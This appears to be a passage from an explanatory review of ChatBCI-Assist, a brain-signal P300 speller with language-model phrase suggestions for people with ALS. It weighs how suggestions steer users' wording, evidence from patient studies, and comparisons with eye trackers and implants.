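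In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) suggest that users may accept longer predictions more readily as they tire. They offer no measurements, but the idea is plausible for a P300 speller, which demands constant attention. They also propose recording when users accept a close-enough prediction and when they feel compelled to edit it. The Rutgers experiment could not test this properly because a close-enough phrase counted as a success in meaning-based writing.

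There is better evidence that suggestions can influence what people say. When Weinberg was describing a study, the model proposed the ending "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not planned to say that, but it was accurate and he accepted it. Over time he noticed the model pulling conversations toward familiar patterns and vocabulary. Weinberg and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which opinionated writing assistants changed what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. Since suggestions can influence people who type easily, they can probably influence speller users too.

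Users can still spell out any message letter by letter, which is important. However, a message that takes four minutes to spell is of limited use in a conversation that moves on after ten seconds.

Another reply is that everyone uses stock phrases. People who use communication aids rely on them more than most. Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, interviewed nine of them about meetings and found that they commonly prepare and store messages beforehand. One keeps a button for asking whether there is further discussion before a vote. But these users wrote or chose their phrases in advance, when they had time to get the wording right. A language model's phrase appears mid-conversation, and the user has a few seconds to judge it. Letting people store their own phrases beside the generated ones would narrow the difference.

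The most serious reply is that slow, exact speech also silences people. Beneteau and colleagues interviewed some people who needed up to seven minutes to answer a question. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) note in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* that users often make up for the delay by saying only one or two words. A suggested phrase should therefore be compared with what the user would otherwise have managed to say, which may be a single word, such as "neck", or nothing.

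That reply justifies offering phrases, but not every phrase. A caregiver who reads "neck" will ask what is wrong, and may ask again if there is no answer. A caregiver who reads "Yes, I'm fine, thank you" will stop asking. A phrase that only roughly matches what the user means can therefore be worse than a fragment when it keeps the caregiver from asking the question that would have brought out the rest.

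Designers can reduce the steering by tying phrases to something the user has written. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, a program in which the user types a heavily abbreviated message and a language model expands it. Two people with ALS who typed by eye gaze wrote 29 to 60 percent faster with it than with their usual methods. ChatBCI-Assist does something similar when it builds a request around "water", although a single word constrains the model less. Weinberg's app instead let him accept a suggestion up to any word he chose and write the rest himself.

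### What users of communication aids report

Users view suggested phrases more favorably than the argument about steering might imply. In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 users of communication aids tried live suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. They believed the phrases could save them time and effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style and preferences.

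Extending a reply can change its meaning as well as its style. When somebody asked how things were going and the user typed "OK", one of the suggestions was "I'm doing well, thanks". A person who is only OK might accept that suggestion when replying to an acquaintance but reject it when replying to a doctor.

Weinberg's diary is similarly mixed. On average, he rated the suggestions 3.61 out of 5 for helpfulness and his control over how the app represented his voice 3.94. The people he talked to were less sure whose words they were reading. He shows his screen while typing, so they could see suggestions before he accepted them, and one friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

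Professionals and users seem to fear somewhat different things. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) report in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the communication app company AssistiveWare, that professionals worry about models altering or inventing content, while users are concerned about style and tone. A conference abstract from ISAAC, the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, adds that users also fear undue judgment about authorship. That fear is reasonable, because a caregiver who suspects the AI behind every sentence may ignore a real complaint. Trusting every suggested sentence is also risky, since the caregiver may act on something the user never meant.

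Griffiths and colleagues compare some uses of language models with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, supposedly to help them type. Controlled tests showed that the messages came overwhelmingly from the helper. The comparison fits a device that detects a spoken question and answers it without the user's input. It fits ChatBCI-Assist much less well, provided the user understands the phrases and has to select one before it counts as their message. Griffiths and colleagues treat understanding and consciously choosing a message as the ethically important difference.

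The kind of test that discredited facilitated communication can also be used to check a speller. The experimenter gives the user information that neither the helper nor the program has, and checks whether it appears in the message. Copying a sentence exactly is such a test as long as the language model has no access to the target sentence. The healthy volunteers' results are therefore good evidence that users can control the text. Conversation is a weaker test because a model given the question can produce a sensible answer even when the computer has misread the brain signal.

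### Three hard cases

Suppose a user wants to write "Ask Marek" and has spelled the name as far as MAR. The next letter should be E, but the language model gives K, for "Mark", 50 times the probability of E. If these are the only two candidates, K starts at 98 percent. A noisy first round of flashes might only double the odds of E against K. K would still be at 96 percent, above a 95 percent stopping threshold, so the system would select it and the screen would show MARK. If a clearer signal quadrupled the odds of E in every round, K would fall to 93 percent after the first round, the flashes would continue, and E would pass the threshold after the fifth.

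The system has identified the wrong letter, although the result looks like an ordinary name. The user can delete the K and try again, but the same prior will apply. Limiting the prior's advantage to ten to one would solve the problem in this example, because K would reach only 83 percent after the noisy round. Frisch and colleagues suggest reducing the language model's weight when a user is making many corrections, and testing systems with rare words and proper names. Those tests would be especially useful for ChatBCI-Assist if it uses priors for letters.

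The second user is a blunt speaker who would have said "Move my leg" but selects "Could you please move my leg?" The computer has identified the choice correctly and the user endorses the request, but the model composed the wording. The user could have typed the blunt version, since its 11 characters take about 34 seconds at the copying speed. Someone who picks the polite phrase anyway may prefer to save the effort, or may want to be polite to a caregiver, as many blunt people are.

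After a thousand such requests, a new caregiver may think of the user as courteous in a way the family would hardly recognize. Pease and Griffiths (2026) describe an authentic voice partly as the feeling that something was made intentionally and reflects a core part of the person. A person's messages as a whole should meet that standard, even if a single request to move a leg doesn't need to.

Learning from the user's own messages would help less than one might expect. Weinberg found himself avoiding swear words and dark jokes once he knew the app was saving everything. The team then removed 269 messages with a filter for offensive language, in part because he did not trust the model to swear at the right moment. He could keep swearing for himself because typing took him little effort, but a speller user who made the same decision would have to spell out every curse. Offering a polite and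 a blunt version of each phrase would be simpler and would not require the program to store anything.

In the third case, a doctor asks a person with ALS whether they agree to a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe that allows long-term use of a ventilator. The screen offers "Yes, I agree to the operation", and the computer selects it as the person's answer. The person did not write this sentence, but that matters little, because people who sign a consent form did not write it either. It is more important that the computer identified the answer correctly, that the person understands it, and that they could have refused or asked a question just as easily.

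One selection is too little evidence for such a decision. At 95 percent accuracy, one choice in 20 is wrong, and a language prior that favors yes makes a mistaken yes more likely. The doctor should confirm the answer on a separate screen without suggestions or a language prior. Sellers and Donchin (2006) tested a suitable kind of display, a P300 system with four choices (YES, NO, PASS and END), on participants including three people with ALS.

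If such a display is 95 percent accurate and its errors fall equally on the other three choices, someone who means NO will get YES once in 60 attempts. Two independent checks would both give this wrong answer only once in 3,600 attempts. Lapses of attention can affect both checks, so it is safer to reverse the second question and ask whether the person wants to refuse the operation. A fault that favors one key would then produce contradictory answers.

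Confirmation does not show that the person understood the decision. To check this, the doctor can ask them to explain in their own words, with phrase suggestions switched off, what the operation would change. The doctor can also leave time for questions. Writing "What happens if I say no?" takes 76 seconds at the healthy volunteers' copying speed, which is a manageable wait for a doctor.

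## Whether the gain would reach people with ALS

The estimate of 76 seconds for "What happens if I say no?" holds only if a person with ALS types as fast as a healthy volunteer, which nobody has tested. Rutgers designed ChatBCI-Assist for people with ALS, but it may not work for them. Even if it does, it may be no better for them than the aid they already have.

The first claim, about the design, is easy to accept. The team tuned the language model to the needs of people with ALS and kept private messages off the internet. The other two claims require tests with people who have ALS, but all the Rutgers speeds come from healthy volunteers. Łysoń reports that the researchers plan such trials, but neither he nor 张 gives a start date, the number of participants or the comparison device.

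Until Rutgers has results from patients, the best evidence comes from older P300 spellers that people with ALS have used.

### P300 spellers in patients' hands

Marchetti and Priftis (2014), in *Effectiveness of the P3-speller in brain–computer interfaces for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis patients*, pooled ten studies and found that about 74 percent of patients' selections were correct (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 85 percent). Results varied so much between studies that Marchetti and Priftis considered the average unreliable. They also counted only the best result for any patient who had tried several versions of the speller, which makes the average somewhat high. On the other hand, most of the studies lasted only one or a few days, so patients had little time to practice. People with ALS had said in a survey that they wanted more than 90 percent accuracy, and that accuracy mattered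 more to them than speed.

An accuracy of 74 percent would slow ChatBCI-Assist considerably. Users who correct every mistake advance an average of 0.48 steps per selection at that accuracy, compared with 0.90 at 95 percent. If the healthy volunteers were 95 percent accurate, which the news accounts don't confirm, a patient who made as many selections per minute at 74 percent accuracy would copy about 10.5 characters per minute instead of 19.7. The slower speed is roughly what the healthy volunteers probably achieved with dictionary prediction.

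But the same errors would also slow the patient's typing with a dictionary, to 5.6 characters per minute. The relative gain from the language model could therefore carry over to patients even if the speed does not. Adaptive stopping, which helped the people with ALS in Mainsah's study, could also keep accuracy higher.

The most informative test of a P300 speller in daily life is Wolpaw and colleagues' *Independent home use of a brain-computer interface by people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2018). Of 42 people who agreed to take part, 37 tried the system, and nine of them could not use it. The team installed it in 27 homes and trained the caregivers. Twelve participants then left because they died or their disease advanced quickly, and six left because they lost interest. ALS News Today's *Systems Using Brain Signals to Communicate Can Help Advanced ALS Patients* also mentions a preference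 for other assistive devices.

Fourteen people, a third of the original group, completed the training and used the speller independently. Patients and caregivers rated its benefit higher than its burden, and all but one of those who finished the study kept the system. These ratings are encouraging, but most people who found the speller useless had left by then. The study lasted up to 18 months, which is a long time in advanced ALS. A faster speller might have kept some of the six who lost interest but could not have prevented the twelve departures caused by the disease.

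Some patients value a P300 system for reasons unrelated to typing speed. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, a review of communication aids, describes a woman with long-term ALS who used one to paint. She had lost almost all voluntary movement but operated the painting program independently, and she reported a better quality of life.

A larger trial, listed on MedPath as *Compatibility Between Brain-Computer Interface and High Efficiency Augmentative and Alternative Communication Systems*, combines a BCI with a communication aid and aims to enroll 40 people at one site. It began in September 2024 and accepts participants by invitation. It mainly tests whether the combination is ready for sale, and the listing gives the condition as "non-verbal communication", so the results may reveal little about ALS in particular.

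### When the eyes no longer cooperate

Rutgers hopes to help people whose eye control has become too poor for an eye tracker. But Marchetti and Priftis cite two experiments with healthy people in which P300 spellers also depended on the user's ability to look directly at the wanted item. They concluded that patients who cannot use an eye tracker will probably struggle with a P300 speller as well.

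Eye trackers and P300 spellers do not fail under exactly the same conditions, though. The implant user in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* also had an eye tracker, which he sometimes had to recalibrate when he or the monitor moved or the lighting changed. A P300 speller has no camera to recalibrate. If someone's gaze drifts a little but they still notice the right flash, the speller may work when a tracker would pick the neighboring key. ALS News Today describes the home system as usable by patients who cannot fully control their eye movements. A P300 speller probably works for some people who can't use a tracker, but this group may be small, and many may belong to it for only a few months as their disease progresses.

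Designers can reduce the need for eye movement by showing every item in the same place. The RSVP Keyboard, a speller from Oregon Health & Science University and its partners, flashes letters one after another in the center of the screen, each for a fifth of a second. This method is poorly suited to whole phrases, ChatBCI-Assist's main advantage, because a fifth of a second is too short to read "Please pour me a glass of water." Showing each phrase for two seconds would make a round of ten phrases last 20 seconds, and the program may need several rounds.

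Flicker-based spellers like MindChat may also get around the problem. According to *Brain-computer interface*, such systems can work even when the muscles that move the eyes are paralyzed, because the response to flicker depends on attention rather than eye movement. The user must still be able to see the flickering items, and 40 small keys at the edge of vision are much harder to tell apart than a few large ones.

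Communication remains a largely unsolved problem for people with complete paralysis, who have no voluntary movement left. Marchetti and Priftis call the visual P300 speller useless at this stage, because the eyes no longer move and the corneas dry out. Sounds and touches can also evoke a P300, but the system would then have to read its suggestions aloud. Reading ten two-second phrases would take 20 seconds per round, and the user would have to remember them.

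An implant has helped one person in complete paralysis. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* describes a system that turned the firing rate of the patient's neurons into a tone. He learned to raise or lower the tone to answer yes or no as a computer read letters to him. He wrote about one character per minute, which is extremely slow, but he had no other way to write. One success does not establish that other people in complete paralysis could do the same, and ChatBCI-Assist in its present form could not help them.

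### Do healthy volunteers predict patients?

Peters, Celik and colleagues tested the same changes to a speller on healthy people and on one potential user (*RSVP Keyboard with Inquiry Preview*). The RSVP Keyboard presents ten symbols at a time, and the one the user wants may not be among them. The team added a preview of each set. In one version, users only looked at the preview. In another, they pressed a switch to confirm that the set contained the letter they wanted, and in a third, they pressed it to skip a set that didn't.

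Twenty-four volunteers without disabilities copied short words in all the modes, as did "James", a 55-year-old man who could move only his eyes and, slightly, his head after a brainstem stroke. James pressed the switch with his chin. The table shows how the previews changed the 24 volunteers' average accuracy compared with the standard keyboard, along with James's results.

| Mode | Volunteers: change in letters copied correctly | James: letters copied correctly | James: correct letters per minute |
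|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 57.5% | 1.00 |
| Preview only | −22.7 points | 32.5% | 0.34 |
| Preview, press to confirm | −8.8 points | 75.0% | 1.40 |
| Preview, press to skip | −12.3 points | 42.5% | 0.53 |

Like the volunteers, James did worse with the preview alone and with the skip version. The confirm version slightly lowered the volunteers' average but gave James his best results, so a team that had tested only healthy people might have dropped it.

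The evidence for this reversal is weak. James attempted 40 letters in each mode, so the improvement from 57.5 to 75 percent is a difference of seven letters and could be due to chance. Some volunteers also did better with the confirm version, so he may resemble them. He preferred the standard keyboard anyway, partly because "it's what I'm used to" after about 14 years of working with the research team.

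The absolute speeds probably differed more. Peters and colleagues describe James's performance as comparable to the volunteers', but they estimate that the preview alone slowed the volunteers by 2.89 correct letters per minute. The volunteers must have averaged at least 2.89 on the standard keyboard, then, which is nearly three times James's speed. If the same ratio applied to ChatBCI-Assist, a patient would copy text at about seven characters per minute. James is one man, and he had a stroke, so his results can't be used to forecast speeds for people with ALS. They do illustrate how far a patient's speed could fall below 19.7 characters per minute even when the system works.

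Volunteer studies can also leave out people for whom a system fails. Peters and colleagues excluded seven of 31 healthy recruits, or 23 percent, because the program could not recognize their brain responses well enough during calibration. In Wolpaw's study, 24 percent of the patients who tried the speller could not use it. The systems and criteria were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but ALS is clearly not the only reason a signal can be unusable. The news accounts of ChatBCI-Assist don't mention whether Rutgers screened its volunteers in this way. If it did, the averages describe only people for whom the method works, and some patients would not pass the same screening.

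### Fatigue and setup

Attending to flashes is tiring even for healthy people. In the study by Peters and colleagues, volunteers' accuracy in copying letters was 19.2 percentage points lower in the last of their four modes than in the first. They rated the mental effort at 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale and the physical effort at 1 to 2. The team spread James's tests over four home visits because they were concerned about fatigue.

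Phrase suggestions may well help patients more than volunteers, because someone whose attention fades after 20 good selections could use those selections to spell four or five words or to choose several complete requests. The number of messages patients can write before they have to rest may matter more to them than characters per minute. Measuring this benefit would require a longer test with patients.

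A caregiver has to put the cap on, check that the electrodes make contact and start the program. Calibrating the earlier ChatBCI took almost five minutes of flashes and pauses, and neither news account covers how often a ChatBCI-Assist user would have to repeat this. James's electrodes pressed or rubbed against his wheelchair headrest, causing enough interference that he had to repeat four words. Someone who needs a headrest can't sit forward to avoid this, as a healthy volunteer can.

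Patients may also want functions that a speed test doesn't measure. Before building the preview, Peters and colleagues asked four people with severe speech and physical impairments what a switch should do. All four saw potential in a bell to call a caregiver, a way to pause the flashes, a list of stored phrases and a button to speak the typed message. A person wearing the cap all day would need the first two, to call for help quickly and to rest.

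### The eye tracker as the standard to beat

Most people who could use ChatBCI-Assist would otherwise use an eye tracker, so the comparison with eye trackers matters most. Marchetti and Priftis cite a study in which four people with advanced ALS copied text with a tracker at an average of 17 selections per minute. They could correct their mistakes, and their finished text had no errors. In another study, 30 people with ALS used a tracker for five or six hours a day, mainly to communicate with their caregivers. The tracker took a few minutes to calibrate, and users didn't have to wear anything on their heads.

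The tracker users typed 17 letters per minute, close to ChatBCI-Assist's copying speed of 19.7 characters per minute, even though they were patients and had no word suggestions. If they had the same suggestions as the Rutgers volunteers, who plausibly typed 2.5 to 3.9 characters per selection, 17 selections per minute would produce 42 to 66 characters per minute. Reading the suggestions would slow them down somewhat, but the tracker would probably still be much faster than ChatBCI-Assist.

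Language models have already made eye typing faster for people with ALS. SpeakFaster's gain of 29 to 60 percent is smaller than the Rutgers figures, but it was measured in patients against the way they already typed. The language model is therefore not a reason to choose the cap, because anyone with a working eye tracker could use a similar model without wearing electrodes.

ChatBCI-Assist could become faster than an eye tracker once the tracker makes enough mistakes. Suppose both devices offer the same suggestions, and the brain-controlled speller makes five to eight selections per minute with 95 percent accuracy. If the user corrects every mistake, the speller is faster once the tracker's accuracy falls below about 63 to 71 percent. Many people would find the tracker unbearable well before that, and might prefer a slower device that makes fewer mistakes. However, failing eye control would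 probably lower the speller's accuracy too, so the speller would often overtake the tracker later than this calculation suggests, or not at all.

Larger targets can keep an eye tracker usable for longer. The participant in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* tried using his eyes to select squares in a grid. He conveyed only 0.80 bits per second with 196 squares, each about three quarters of an inch wide, but 2.59 bits per second, or 155 per minute, with 36 squares more than twice as wide. The second rate is about 50% higher than the 103 bits per minute that Parthasarathy and colleagues estimated as the ceiling for a P300 speller with 36 items. For a patient who struggles with an eye tracker, a screen with fewer, larger keys may be a better first step than an EEG cap.

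Many users are still dissatisfied with eye trackers. Brown University reports that patients often describe their communication devices as slow, error-prone and hard to use, and that some give up on them. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* notes that trackers are more widely used and easier to obtain than BCIs, but also cites reports that BCIs were more accurate and easier to use. Marchetti and Priftis knew of no study that directly compared a tracker with a P300 speller in people with ALS, so the patients and systems in these reports may have differed a lot.

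### What an implant offers, and what it requires

Implants are much faster. In 2023, a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed four small arrays with 64 electrodes each in the brain of Casey Harrell, a 45-year-old man with ALS. His arms and legs were weak and his speech was very hard to understand, but he could still move his eyes and, to some extent, his neck. When he tries to speak, a computer estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models turn the sounds into words.

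UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (June 2026) reports on nearly two years of home use. Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours and averaged 56 words per minute. Producing his nearly two million words at the Rutgers volunteers' copying speed would have taken about 8,300 hours.

The announcement also gives an accuracy of over 99 percent, but this was measured at a slower speed than 56 words per minute. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Harrell exceeded 99 percent at 30.6 words per minute, when he read sentences from a screen and tried to say them aloud. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, he reached 49.7 words per minute with 96.5 percent accuracy. In daily life, the system got 53 percent of his sentences completely right. He corrected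 another 13 percent and rated 26 percent as mostly correct.

Harrell's earlier ways of communicating were still much slower. He typed letter by letter at 6.3 words per minute with a head-controlled mouse, or spoke through expert interpreters at 6.8. At five characters per word, healthy volunteers using ChatBCI-Assist wrote 3.9 words per minute when copying text and 6.1 when they only had to convey the meaning. For someone with Harrell's abilities in 2023, a head-controlled mouse would therefore have been at least as fast as ChatBCI-Assist.

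Implants can also restore typing. A system Brown University described in March 2026 reached about 22 words per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon who was not involved, called it "dramatically faster than most earlier neural spellers". The table compares these speeds and the abilities of the people who achieved them.

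| Method | Users | Task | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBCI-Assist | Ten healthy volunteers | Exact copying | 3.9 |
| ChatBCI-Assist | Ten healthy volunteers | Meaning-based writing | 6.1 |
| Eye tracker, letter by letter | Four people with advanced ALS | Copying | about 3.4 |
| Head mouse, letter by letter | Harrell, who could move his neck a little | Typing | 6.3 |
| Typing implant | One person with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury | Typing by attempted finger movements | up to about 22 |
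| Speech implant | Harrell, who could still attempt speech | Daily conversation | 56 |

In November 2026, the UC Davis researchers announced that they could turn brain signals directly into a voice instead of producing text first. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports a delay of only 10 milliseconds for a man with ALS. With the text-based system, Harrell typically waits almost two seconds after a sentence for the final version, long enough to miss a chance to interrupt or laugh along. The article says listeners could understand 94 percent of the words, but that figure comes from a reanalysis of the data rather than live conversation, and outside experts want to see tests in real time. A woman with ALS who had trained as a singer was also able to sing a musical scale.

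A speller that selects items on a screen cannot offer anything comparable to a voice. But Harrell had to accept brain surgery to get one, and two connectors now stick out through his skin. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card), he explains that with ALS "you have a different calculation of risk". He was losing the ability to be understood by almost anyone, and with it his livelihood. Another patient could reasonably weigh the same risks differently, particularly one who can still use an eye tracker.

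The system also needs daily setup. Harrell's wife starts the computers, cleans the skin around the connectors and plugs him in, which takes about 20 minutes, and he then calibrates it for about five. After that, it can run for up to 19 hours without further help. At first, a researcher had to be present, and Harrell used the system for an average of 3.7 hours a day. When his caregivers were allowed to set it up themselves, the average rose to 9.5 hours, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Rutgers should note that increase, because even a fast speller will get little use if only an engineer can start it. The equipment fills a cart and stays in the house, and the improvement Harrell and Card most want is a portable, wireless version.

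A fully implanted system avoids the connectors but has so far been much slower. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* describes one that let a woman with late-stage ALS type at home with 89 percent accuracy by trying to move her hand. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* reports that she used it independently for about seven years without a major technical failure. The implant was at first a backup, but it became her only means of communication as her eye tracker became unreliable.

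Her case supports Rutgers's hope that a BCI can take over from a tracker, but it also suggests that the BCI may not work indefinitely. Vansteensel and colleagues, who developed the system, found that her use declined after six years and ended when she could no longer control it reliably. The hardware still worked, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that brain tissue had shrunk, probably because of the disease. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* is therefore too optimistic in stating that BCIs can be used throughout the disease. An important open question for ChatBCI-Assist is whether the P300 lasts longer than the signals for movement.

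Hardly anyone can get an implant at present. ALS News Today's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to communicate* reports that BrainGate2, the trial Harrell joined, is enrolling up to 22 people at five centers in the United States. US law restricts the device to research. An EEG cap requires no surgery, and a patient can try it for an afternoon. For someone who qualifies for a trial and accepts the operation, the difference between 4 and 56 words per minute is probably worth a lot of inconvenience. For now, almost everyone else with ALS has to choose between an eye tracker and a system such as ChatBCI-Assist.

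### A trial against people's own eye trackers

CHOICE, a study that began recruiting in November 2026, is designed to compare these two kinds of device. Cognixion, a company in Santa Barbara, California, makes a headset that needs no surgery and combines EEG with augmented reality, which overlays images on the user's surroundings. ALS News Today's *Cognixion seeks ALS patients for clinical trial of BCI headset* describes an earlier trial. The Priority Review's *Cognixion enrolls 30 adults with ALS in NIH-funded brain-computer interface study* (2026), an automated summary of the trial record and the company's announcement, describes the design of CHOICE.

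Thirty adults with ALS will use three options at home over 12 weeks: their own eye tracker, Cognixion's system with the headset display, and the same system with an ordinary screen. They will be assigned an option in some sessions and choose one in others. The main outcome is how many minutes a day they voluntarily use each option. The researchers will also measure communication speed, accuracy, workload, quality of life and the burden on caregivers.

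This is a much better test of benefit than a copying task in a laboratory, because participants compare the new device with one they know, in the place where they need it, and can stop using it if it isn't worth the trouble. Having the old tracker there is especially valuable, because a BCI can easily seem impressive compared with letter-by-letter spelling and still be less useful than the tracker.

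Minutes of use are hard to interpret, however, because the same conversation takes longer on a slower device. A hundred words take 25 minutes at four words per minute but 10 minutes at ten words per minute. People may also use a new device more out of curiosity, although this should fade over 12 weeks. A trained caregiver must be present for the sessions, so the minutes partly depend on the caregiver's schedule. The study is not randomized, and its principal investigator works for the company that makes the headset, although the US National Institutes of Health funds the study.

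The entry criteria also leave out some of the people Rutgers most wants to help. Participants must have used an eye tracker for at least 30 days or be evaluating one, be able to keep their eyes open unaided for at least 30 minutes, and have another reliable way to say yes or no. Someone who gave up on their tracker a year ago would not qualify. The main results, due in April 2028, will be about Cognixion's device rather than ChatBCI-Assist.

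Rutgers could improve this design by giving both the eye tracker and the cap the same tuned language model. Otherwise, a good result for ChatBCI-Assist might only show that people with ALS need better suggestions on the devices they already own. The trial should also recruit people whose eye control is deteriorating and follow them long enough to learn whether the speller still works once they can no longer use the tracker. Time per understood message, the number of messages a person can write before tiring, and the caregiver's daily work would be more useful outcomes than characters per minute alone.
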